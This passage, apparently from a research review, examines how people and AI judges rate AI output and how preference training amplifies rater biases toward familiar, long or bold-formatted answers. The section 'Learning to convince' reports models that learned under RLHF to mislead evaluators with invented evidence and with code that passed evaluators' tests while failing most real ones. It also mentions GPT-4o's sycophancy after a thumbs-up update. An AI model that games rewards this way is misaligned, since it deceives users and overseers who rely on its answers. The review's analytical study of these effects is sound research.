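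General readers also agreed little with each other. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on quality for the first set of excerpts, while trained readers scored 0.41. Careful readers can disagree just as much, so the low score may not reflect a lack of skill. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used seven English and psychology students, chosen from 70 applicants partly for their experience in reviewing short stories. They compared 60 pairs of stories by models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and their agreement was 0.07. One student preferred the story by the model trained for step-by-step reasoning in 80% of pairs, and another did so in 37%. The researchers' quality checks suggested that the students had done the work properly but valued different things. When two texts are about equally good, a split vote may be the correct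 result.

### How reliable the experts are

Experts disagree about research as well as fiction. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. Two experts looking at the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A language model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, and with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Hiring one scientist in place of one lay rater may therefore help less than one would hope, at least for complete research reports, and a panel is safer.

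Experts can also react to the source of an answer. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which medical answers came from an AI rated them well below the doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness. The six who did not know saw no significant difference. The groups were tiny and contained different people, but such a large difference is hard to explain by chance. In the interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI writing began to value literature more for the writer's process and intention, and less for the text itself. That may be a reasonable view of literature, but it makes expert opinion a less independent measure of a text's quality.

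Experts are still useful as judges. The person who knew Italian comics could catch the error because it concerned a matter of fact. Expertise probably helps most with mistakes of that kind, and least where experts have no settled standard.

### Judging a tool by using it

Programmers should have an advantage over readers, since they can run the code. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) tested whether programmers are more productive with the help they prefer. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), 213 experienced programmers worked either without AI or with one of several models, which completed their code or answered questions in a chat. Their preferences did not always match their measured performance. The models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, are now obsolete.

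The best-known measurement of such a mismatch comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR paid 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

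The table shows how the developers' impressions compared with the measurements, along with METR's later figures. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
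| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Outsiders did worse than the developers. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The headlines overstated how certain it is that AI slowed these developers down. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the data with a method suited to a sample of only 16 people and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. But that interval is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had experienced, so the evidence that they misjudged the tool is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

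Experience with the tasks barely corrected the developers' beliefs, which moved only from 24% to 20%. This is less surprising given that they did each task either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Ordinary use of a product also rarely shows users the result they would have had without it, so they rarely learn from experience how much it helps.

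METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The raw results lean toward a speedup, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because AI had become too popular. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true speedup is likely larger. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. METR did not report whether developers had become better at estimating their own speed.

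They may still overestimate it. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The survey did not measure how long the work took, so the reported speeds cannot be checked. But METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

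METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier experiment, and METR leans toward thinking this made their answers more realistic. If so, people can learn to discount their impressions after seeing a measurement. But the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may speed up their work less than other people's. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, and again the survey doesn't show whether they had become more skilled or only more enthusiastic.

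People sometimes underestimate how much an AI tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers recruited online finished a standard exercise 56% faster with the tool but guessed that it had made them about 35% more productive. They were building a very basic web server, and it is easy to see when such a program works, whereas METR's developers had to meet the standards of large existing projects. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that, across the field, studies report more positive effects when they ask programmers about their productivity than when they measure it.

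These studies are better evidence about whether customers keep the right product than about whether raters pick the right answer, because someone can misjudge how long a job took and still recognize good code. The Copilot result is closer to a case of unrecognized ability than METR's result, because the Copilot users got more from the tool than they realized, while the developers in METR's study overrated theirs.

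### Unfamiliar work

Work can also be unfamiliar without being difficult to judge. A programmer may be able to check a strange-looking solution and still give it a lower score because it is strange. To test whether people do this, a researcher has to hold quality equal and vary only how familiar the work looks.

People who dislike uncertainty may fail to recognize that an idea is creative. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo put some participants in a frame of mind where they wanted to avoid uncertainty. These participants associated creativity with unpleasant things more than they associated practicality with them, even if they said they valued creativity. They also gave lower creativity ratings than other participants did to a novel idea, a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot. People often cite the paper's two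 experiments as evidence of a bias against novelty, but they don't quite show one, because they didn't compare the shoe with an equally good ordinary one, and nobody had established whether the shoe would work.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They organized a real grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned proposals to expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, and reviewers could not have caused this by choosing which proposals to read, because the assignment was random. Some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores because they were less likely to succeed, but the experiment did not follow the projects to find out.

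The same data allow a cleaner comparison, because different reviewers scored the same proposal and its quality was therefore constant. Reviewers whose expertise was closer to the proposal's subject gave it lower scores, which goes against the idea that people simply dislike what they don't know. They may have seen more of its flaws or held work in their own field to a higher standard. A proposal could still score lower for being new to everyone, even though being outside a reviewer's specialty tended to raise its score.

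Weak evidence suggests that AI judges, at least, do not always penalize strange ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* describes a method that looks for research directions that make sense but that scientists would be unlikely to think of. A language model ranked ten reports from this method slightly higher on average than ten based on ideas from Claude, and further above ten based on ideas from Gemini. The typical report from the method ranked about level with the typical one from Claude, so this is not evidence that strangeness helps. A model's ranking also cannot establish whether the ideas were right.

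A researcher could isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by asking programmers to choose between paired programs that pass the same tests and run at the same speed, one written conventionally and the other in an odd but readable way. Studies of typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar text when correctness is equal, come closest to this design.

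## What preference data teaches a model to do

If raters prefer a conventional program to an equally good unconventional one by 55 votes to 45, a model trained on those votes might write conventional code about 55% of the time, or almost always. Experiments on wording, length and formatting suggest that training often amplifies a bias in the votes.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters give little weight to factual errors when they judge an answer as a whole. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, mostly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers by language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less.

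To test whether raters don't notice such errors or just don't mind them, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in the authoritative answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, but crowdworkers reported more. The cautious answers also got the lowest quality ratings, which some deserved because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

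Across all the answers, how assertive a text sounded had a correlation of 0.68 with how good raters thought it was. This alone doesn't show that raters favor confidence, because good answers may sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings, which was an early hint that training passes the bias on. But the models differed in many other ways, and all of them are now obsolete. In Denecke and Gabarron's more recent study of medical advice, a confident tone made little difference to lay readers, so the effect probably depends on the subject and on how the answers sound.

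### Bold text and lists

A bias toward some feature of an answer is easier to follow through training when a computer can count that feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the winning and losing answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Voters may like formatting, or the better answers may be longer and better organized.

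For AI judges, the researchers could separate these explanations. They removed the bold from answers that contained it, which left two versions with the same words. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The researchers didn't run this test on people.

They then trained a reward model on data from which they had deleted every answer with bold text, and it still scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of test pairs. When they added pairs that differed only in bold text, with the bold version marked as the winner, the figure rose to 88%, although these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data. Adding the same share of pairs favoring lists raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. So few pairs probably have this much influence because nothing except the formatting can explain their labels.

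Language models trained with these reward models used more bold text and more lists. A Llama model used more of both even when its reward model was trained without the added pairs. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that adding bold text is a much easier way to raise the score than improving the content.

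*Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 review of such problems, cites evidence that training also greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. The review argues that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another. For example, two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to want a longer answer. This doesn't happen with every correction. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues reduced one reward model's win rate for bold text from 89% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard test.

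None of this has to harm an unrecognized ability. The Epley maneuver is a sequence of steps, so an answer that numbers them might win more votes than one that gives the same advice in a paragraph. A preference for familiar content is more dangerous, because lying back with the head over the edge of the bed is not the advice people expect, and a different layout cannot change that.

### Measuring the preference for familiar text

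The most direct estimate of typicality bias comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They write the score that raters' choices give to an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would write that answer to the prompt. Since a base model learns from an enormous amount of text, the researchers treat a high probability as a sign of familiarity. α is how much raters reward familiarity on top of usefulness, and would be zero if they didn't care about it. The last term, ε, is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

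To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

More familiar answers won more often. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, α was 0.57, and with GLM 4.5 it was 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. If an answer was one standard deviation more familiar than its rival, its odds of winning were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, and it won 17 to 19 percentage points more often than an answer one standard deviation less familiar than its rival. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

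These estimates probably overstate the bias. The researchers held correctness equal, but not clarity or completeness. A garbled answer is both improbable and unhelpful, and a rater who marks it down for being garbled isn't showing a bias against unfamiliar answers. The correctness scores are also human ratings, not test results, so two answers with equal scores may not have been equally correct. If raters gave the head turns and the antihistamines the same correctness score, the data would treat them as equally correct.

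A second check covered four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not adjust for correctness and a base model may give correct answers higher probabilities. In addition, GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

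### How training sharpens it

Developers usually don't train a model to get the highest score at any cost, since it might drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. They subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues take this to be the base model and write the training goal as the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small β lets the model move further. The best possible solution has a known form:

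π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its score. If we now put the biased score into this formula, the familiarity term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels because all answers to the prompt share it. This leaves

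π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The base model already favors familiar answers, and the reward for familiarity adds to that advantage. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the base model's preference.

Suppose a model has two equally good answers and gives the more familiar one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring the two probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling them to sum to 1, the trained model gives the familiar answer 69% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues set β to 0.1 in some of their training runs. With that value and α at 0.57, γ is 6.7, and the model gives the familiar answer about 94% of the time.

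The numbers are only illustrative, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the formula needs α divided by 200. This lowers γ to about 1.03, and the split stays close to 60/40.

The bias can still have a large effect on answers that differ noticeably in style. If the antihistamine answer is one standard deviation more familiar per token than the head-turn answer, it scores about 0.35 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the antihistamine answer by exp(3.5), or about 33. A model that recommended each treatment half the time before training would then recommend the head turns about 3% of the time. This assumes that training reaches the theoretical optimum, which it may not.

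This narrowing is called mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that tells the same joke about a mugged cup of coffee five times in a row. Rewording the request can bring back much of the missing variety, so training has at least partly suppressed that variety rather than removed it. Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, can leave a model less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

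### When a better answer still wins

A large enough advantage in quality overcomes the bias. In the vertigo example, unfamiliarity lowers the head turns' score by 0.35 points. The head turns still score higher if their quality advantage is larger than that, which means raters would choose them at least 59% of the time when both answers looked equally familiar. A small β then favors them, because it magnifies quality as much as familiarity. With a quality advantage of 1 point, the trained model would recommend them more than 99% of the time.

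But if raters can't tell that the head turns work better, they see the two answers as roughly equal and pick the more familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker among equally useful answers. When raters don't recognize an ability, the bias also decides between answers that only seem equally useful to them.

Preference training should therefore mostly keep unusual answers whose merit is easy to see, such as a strange program that visibly runs ten times faster, and most often remove those whose merit takes a week to appear. None of these studies tested this directly. The estimate of α comes from ratings, and the sharpening comes from a formula. A direct test would train two models on the same ratings, one with the familiarity term and one without, and then measure how often each solved checkable problems by unusual methods.

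### Learning to convince

If raters approve answers that look right, training might also teach a model to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using people as raters and tasks with correct answers known in advance. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's preferences. In a reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote solutions to difficult problems.

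The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of answers in the same kind of task, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule was meant to imitate the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the change in how often they approved answers and in how often they approved wrong ones. The second measure covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

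| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from the same kind of task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper reports these increases in mistaken approval as 24% for reading and 18% for programming, but they are percentage points. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program it wrote before training.

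Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not further training in general.

### The missing stories

Ordinary preference training may be less flawed than the rewards in this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program cut each story to its first 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. The model in training therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models, which received none of the story, couldn't have recognized it.

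When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the Arena-based reward model, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. In this new setup, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

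Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the missing text. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the stories mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have helped to remove it. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

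Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the human study, and repeated only one of the three training setups. In the programming task, the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That might encourage dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. The programming result is therefore better supported than the reading results.

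In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may still have this problem. They did not instruct the model to deceive people or reward it for doing so, and they maintain that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices. The earlier research it followed had also given judges other help, such as debates between models and a tool that checked quotations.

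The reply is reasonable, because a reward model without the story is a fair stand-in for a rater who never reads it. So the experiment shows what happens when judges cannot see quality at all, the extreme case of an unrecognized ability. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where raters see part of what matters. The rise to 72% is even evidence against the general claim that models lose abilities, because a model got better at checkable work while learning from a reward model based on human preferences. However, the work was reading comprehension, where correct answers don't look strange to anyone.

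Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators, such as GPT-4o after an update that used thumbs-up data.

### When the judge is another model

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of human raters to compare answers, which might protect some unrecognized abilities. For example, a model trained on medical textbooks can identify the purpose of the Epley maneuver, which most human raters don't know. But AI judges have their own biases, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found severe ones in most of the judges it tested, including strong models.

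One of these biases resembles the human preference for familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that AI judges favor text they can easily predict, perhaps even over text that is factually better. Reward models may have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that they may reward the recognizable style of models whose answers were common in the reward models' training data, rather than quality.

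In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Judges also found their own family's text easier to predict, with each token about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this reduced the measured favoritism by 61%, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the favoritism. Differences in quality probably don't explain it, because the effect stayed about as large after adjusting for human judgments of the same answers.

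This suggests a possible feedback loop, in which training makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model reward predictable writing as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this loop in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage, starting with the base model, write very short stories and judge pairs of stories from the other family.

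The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Nearly all of this drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference data therefore did not directly cause most of the change in these two families, though the example answers may have come from models that earlier preferences had shaped. The preference stage did make the stories more predictable by another measure, in which each family's own trained model scored them.

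Nik Khah and Bahreini asked AI judges which story was better, and estimated that training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as 1 percentage point. The data cannot rule out an increase of about 5 points for stories that differed widely in predictability. The study used only ten writing prompts and models of 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the much larger judges that leading companies use. Its finding is also compatible with Awuni and colleagues' result, because a judge can favor familiar text without having learned to do so in the later stages of training.

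Another difficulty also affects the human estimates of α. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so the more predictable story might also have been the better one. The researchers tried to use one model to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but failed. When they made the model's word choices more random, one story showed a river on a map and then explained that the river hadn't existed for centuries. In six of eight sample pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story without knowing which one it was. Some of the apparent bias toward familiar text may therefore be a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

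Training changed the judges more in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families chose the longer one more often after training. They also stopped applying the word "creative" correctly. The base models rated a story more creative than a scrambled copy of its own words 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained judge failed this test, mostly by giving the same letter regardless of the order. One Zephyr judge rated the scrambled words more creative 87% of the time, but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which version was better.

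## What votes on public leaderboards reward

Public leaderboards record what people choose when nobody tells them what to look for. Paid raters follow instructions, but visitors to Arena ask their own questions and judge the answers by whatever standard they like. Arena has released well over a million of their votes, so researchers can work out which features of an answer tend to win votes.

### From blind votes to ranks

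Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, and visitors who like neither answer can mark both as bad. To rank the models, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model one score. It reports the scores on a scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and 17 points about 52%.

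In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users' experience suggested. In response, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

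Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ measures how much that feature affects votes. For length, z is the difference divided by the total length of both answers. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives a z of 0.33, but 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02.

The regression can separate the effect of a model's style from the effect of the model itself because the length of a model's answers varies from question to question, and the votes on those answers show how much length matters. Suppose a wordy model wins 60% of its comparisons, a lead of about 0.4 points on the logit scale. If its extra length is normally worth 0.3 points, style control leaves it a lead of 0.1, so it would win about 53% of the time against rivals whose answers are as long.

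When Arena adjusted its rankings for response length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect on votes than formatting. Arena later tried adjusting for emoji and emotional tone too.

Style control can only remove a preference that someone has thought of and a computer can measure. It adds no information about whether an answer works. If the antihistamine answer and the head-turn answer have the same length and layout, style control does not adjust the votes between them.

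### What an error costs

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what Arena voters value. It uses 128,317 votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 on 105 models. GLM 5.2, a language model, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The researchers then estimated how much voters cared about accuracy, thirteen features of style and the model behind the answer, and how much voters differed.

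Accuracy mattered most, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. With style and model held equal, a typical user picks an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 73% of the time, and almost never picks an answer scored 0. But a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Under the scoring rules, a 7 can contain a minor error or an unsupported claim.

Extra length can make up for an error of this size. An answer loses 0.29 logits when its accuracy drops from 10 to 7, but gains 0.39 from one standard deviation of extra length. (The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, so this probably means about three times as many words.) The longer, less accurate answer is therefore 0.10 logits ahead and wins about 52% of the time.

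How voters weigh accuracy against length also depends on the prompt. Some prompts call for long, heavily formatted answers. On a prompt one standard deviation above average in this respect, the same error lowers an answer's odds of winning by only 0.17 logits and the same extra length raises them by 0.55, so the less accurate answer wins about 59% of the time. Extra length doesn't make up for serious errors, though. On an average prompt, a drop in accuracy from 10 to 3 lowers the odds by 1.3 logits, and the answer still loses about 71% of the time after the bonus for length.

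A voter who picks the longer answer may be choosing it for its substance, since extra words often carry extra content. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample and agreed with GLM on whether an answer was poor, middling or good about 81% of the time, but it confirmed only 46% of the middling ratings. Random scoring errors make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, so the true figure may be above 57%. If AI judges and voters miss the same plausible mistakes, that makes accuracy look more important than it is.

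About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. This figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, but the data fit equally well if 10% mildly prefer them. Fradkin and colleagues also treated every vote as independent, so some of the 16% may care about accuracy on only some questions.

None of this directly measures whether voters recognize an unfamiliar ability. The antihistamine answer might get a perfect score even though it is less useful than the head turns, because nothing in it has to be false. If voters give little weight to small errors that an AI judge can catch, they are probably no better at recognizing advantages that nobody has pointed out, but that is an inference.

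### Giving each user the answer they like

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that generates answers from ten models and shows each user the one they would probably like best. They estimated that users would prefer the service's choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average appeal, 65% of the time. The models it chose had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini. By this estimate, a company could please its users more while serving them models that do worse on benchmarks.

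Keeping Gemini and telling it what the user liked was about as effective. Simulated users then preferred its answers 68% of the time, and nearly all of the improvement came from links, emoji, tables and length. Links alone accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the estimate counts broken links the same as working ones. No real users voted on these answers, and the simulation assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one question to the next.

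The simulated service also kept more models in use. Gemini answered only 29% of requests, and the eight models outside the top two answered more than half. A version that would lose a winner-takes-all contest could therefore stay in use, as in the example where 49% of customers preferred the head turns. But this service would sort people by whether they like tables and long answers, which has little to do with what they know about the inner ear.

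### A leaderboard that changes with formatting

The French government runs an arena, Compar:IA, where people mostly vote on answers in French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 of its votes that picked a winner. Zilinskas works at Compar:IA.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. After adjustment for length, other formatting, vocabulary and the model's identity, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to about 53%. For varied vocabulary, the odds were 17% higher. A simple preference for predictable text does not easily explain the vocabulary result, although varied vocabulary may just mean that an answer uses more of the specific terms its topic needs.

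These effects are small for one answer, but they add up when a model uses the same style thousands of times. After all the adjustments, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's public website has its own style control, which visitors can turn off. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the two versions of the site's ranking on July 27, 2026:

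| Model | Rank from raw votes | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium (August 2025) | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Few people who follow benchmarks would expect GPT-5.3 to place 47th, so the adjusted ranking looks more believable at the top. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still ranks well above Gemini 3.1 Pro in both columns, even though it scores about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 155.

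As a broader check, the researchers compared their own rankings, which come from a separate release of the data, with the Epoch index. Across 38 models, raw ranks correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that the adjusted ranks are worse, but the results also don't support the idea that adjusted ranks reveal the models' true abilities. The 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the website.

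Public votes give some evidence of which models are better. Although people vote on their own questions without checking much, their rankings largely agree with those from exams in mathematics, science and programming, with a correlation of 0.72. But benchmarks only measure abilities that somebody thought to test. A model could lose a useful skill without changing its rank on either list if neither voters nor test designers know about that skill.

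### When formatting is part of the answer

Formatting often helps people, but style control assumes they would be better off ignoring it. Numbered steps, for example, make the head turns easier for someone lying on a bed to follow. If voters prefer them for that reason, style control subtracts part of a real advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with length, because a complete explanation often has to be longer.

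Some evidence suggests that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they learned from teaching materials. The participants were learning from one text rather than choosing between two, so the result only partly applies to leaderboard votes.

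The French votes also suggest that people reward some formatting when it serves a purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. The researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated, so these figures are rough.

More bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on bold text once they have seen how a model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the gap may also reflect differences between those who continue and those who stop.

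A proper test would show different people the same answer with and without its formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran a version of this test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and it chose the version with bold text much more often. Until someone runs the test on Arena's voters, we won't know how much of the formatting advantage is bias.

### Reports, cake pans and careless voters

When AI work is more substantial, voters have more to judge and can miss more. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people upload a dataset and two AI agents each return a complete analysis with code, figures and a report. The researchers also had three AI models judge 500 of these comparisons. People chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the AI judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11% more often. The AI judges put more emphasis on whether the results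 had been validated and the conclusions had statistical support.

Validation may well be an ability that users don't recognize, since a reader may not notice it is missing until the conclusions fail. However, the comparison shows only that people and AI judges favor different qualities. The AI judges also favored analyses with more tool calls and more generated files, neither of which by itself makes a conclusion more reliable.

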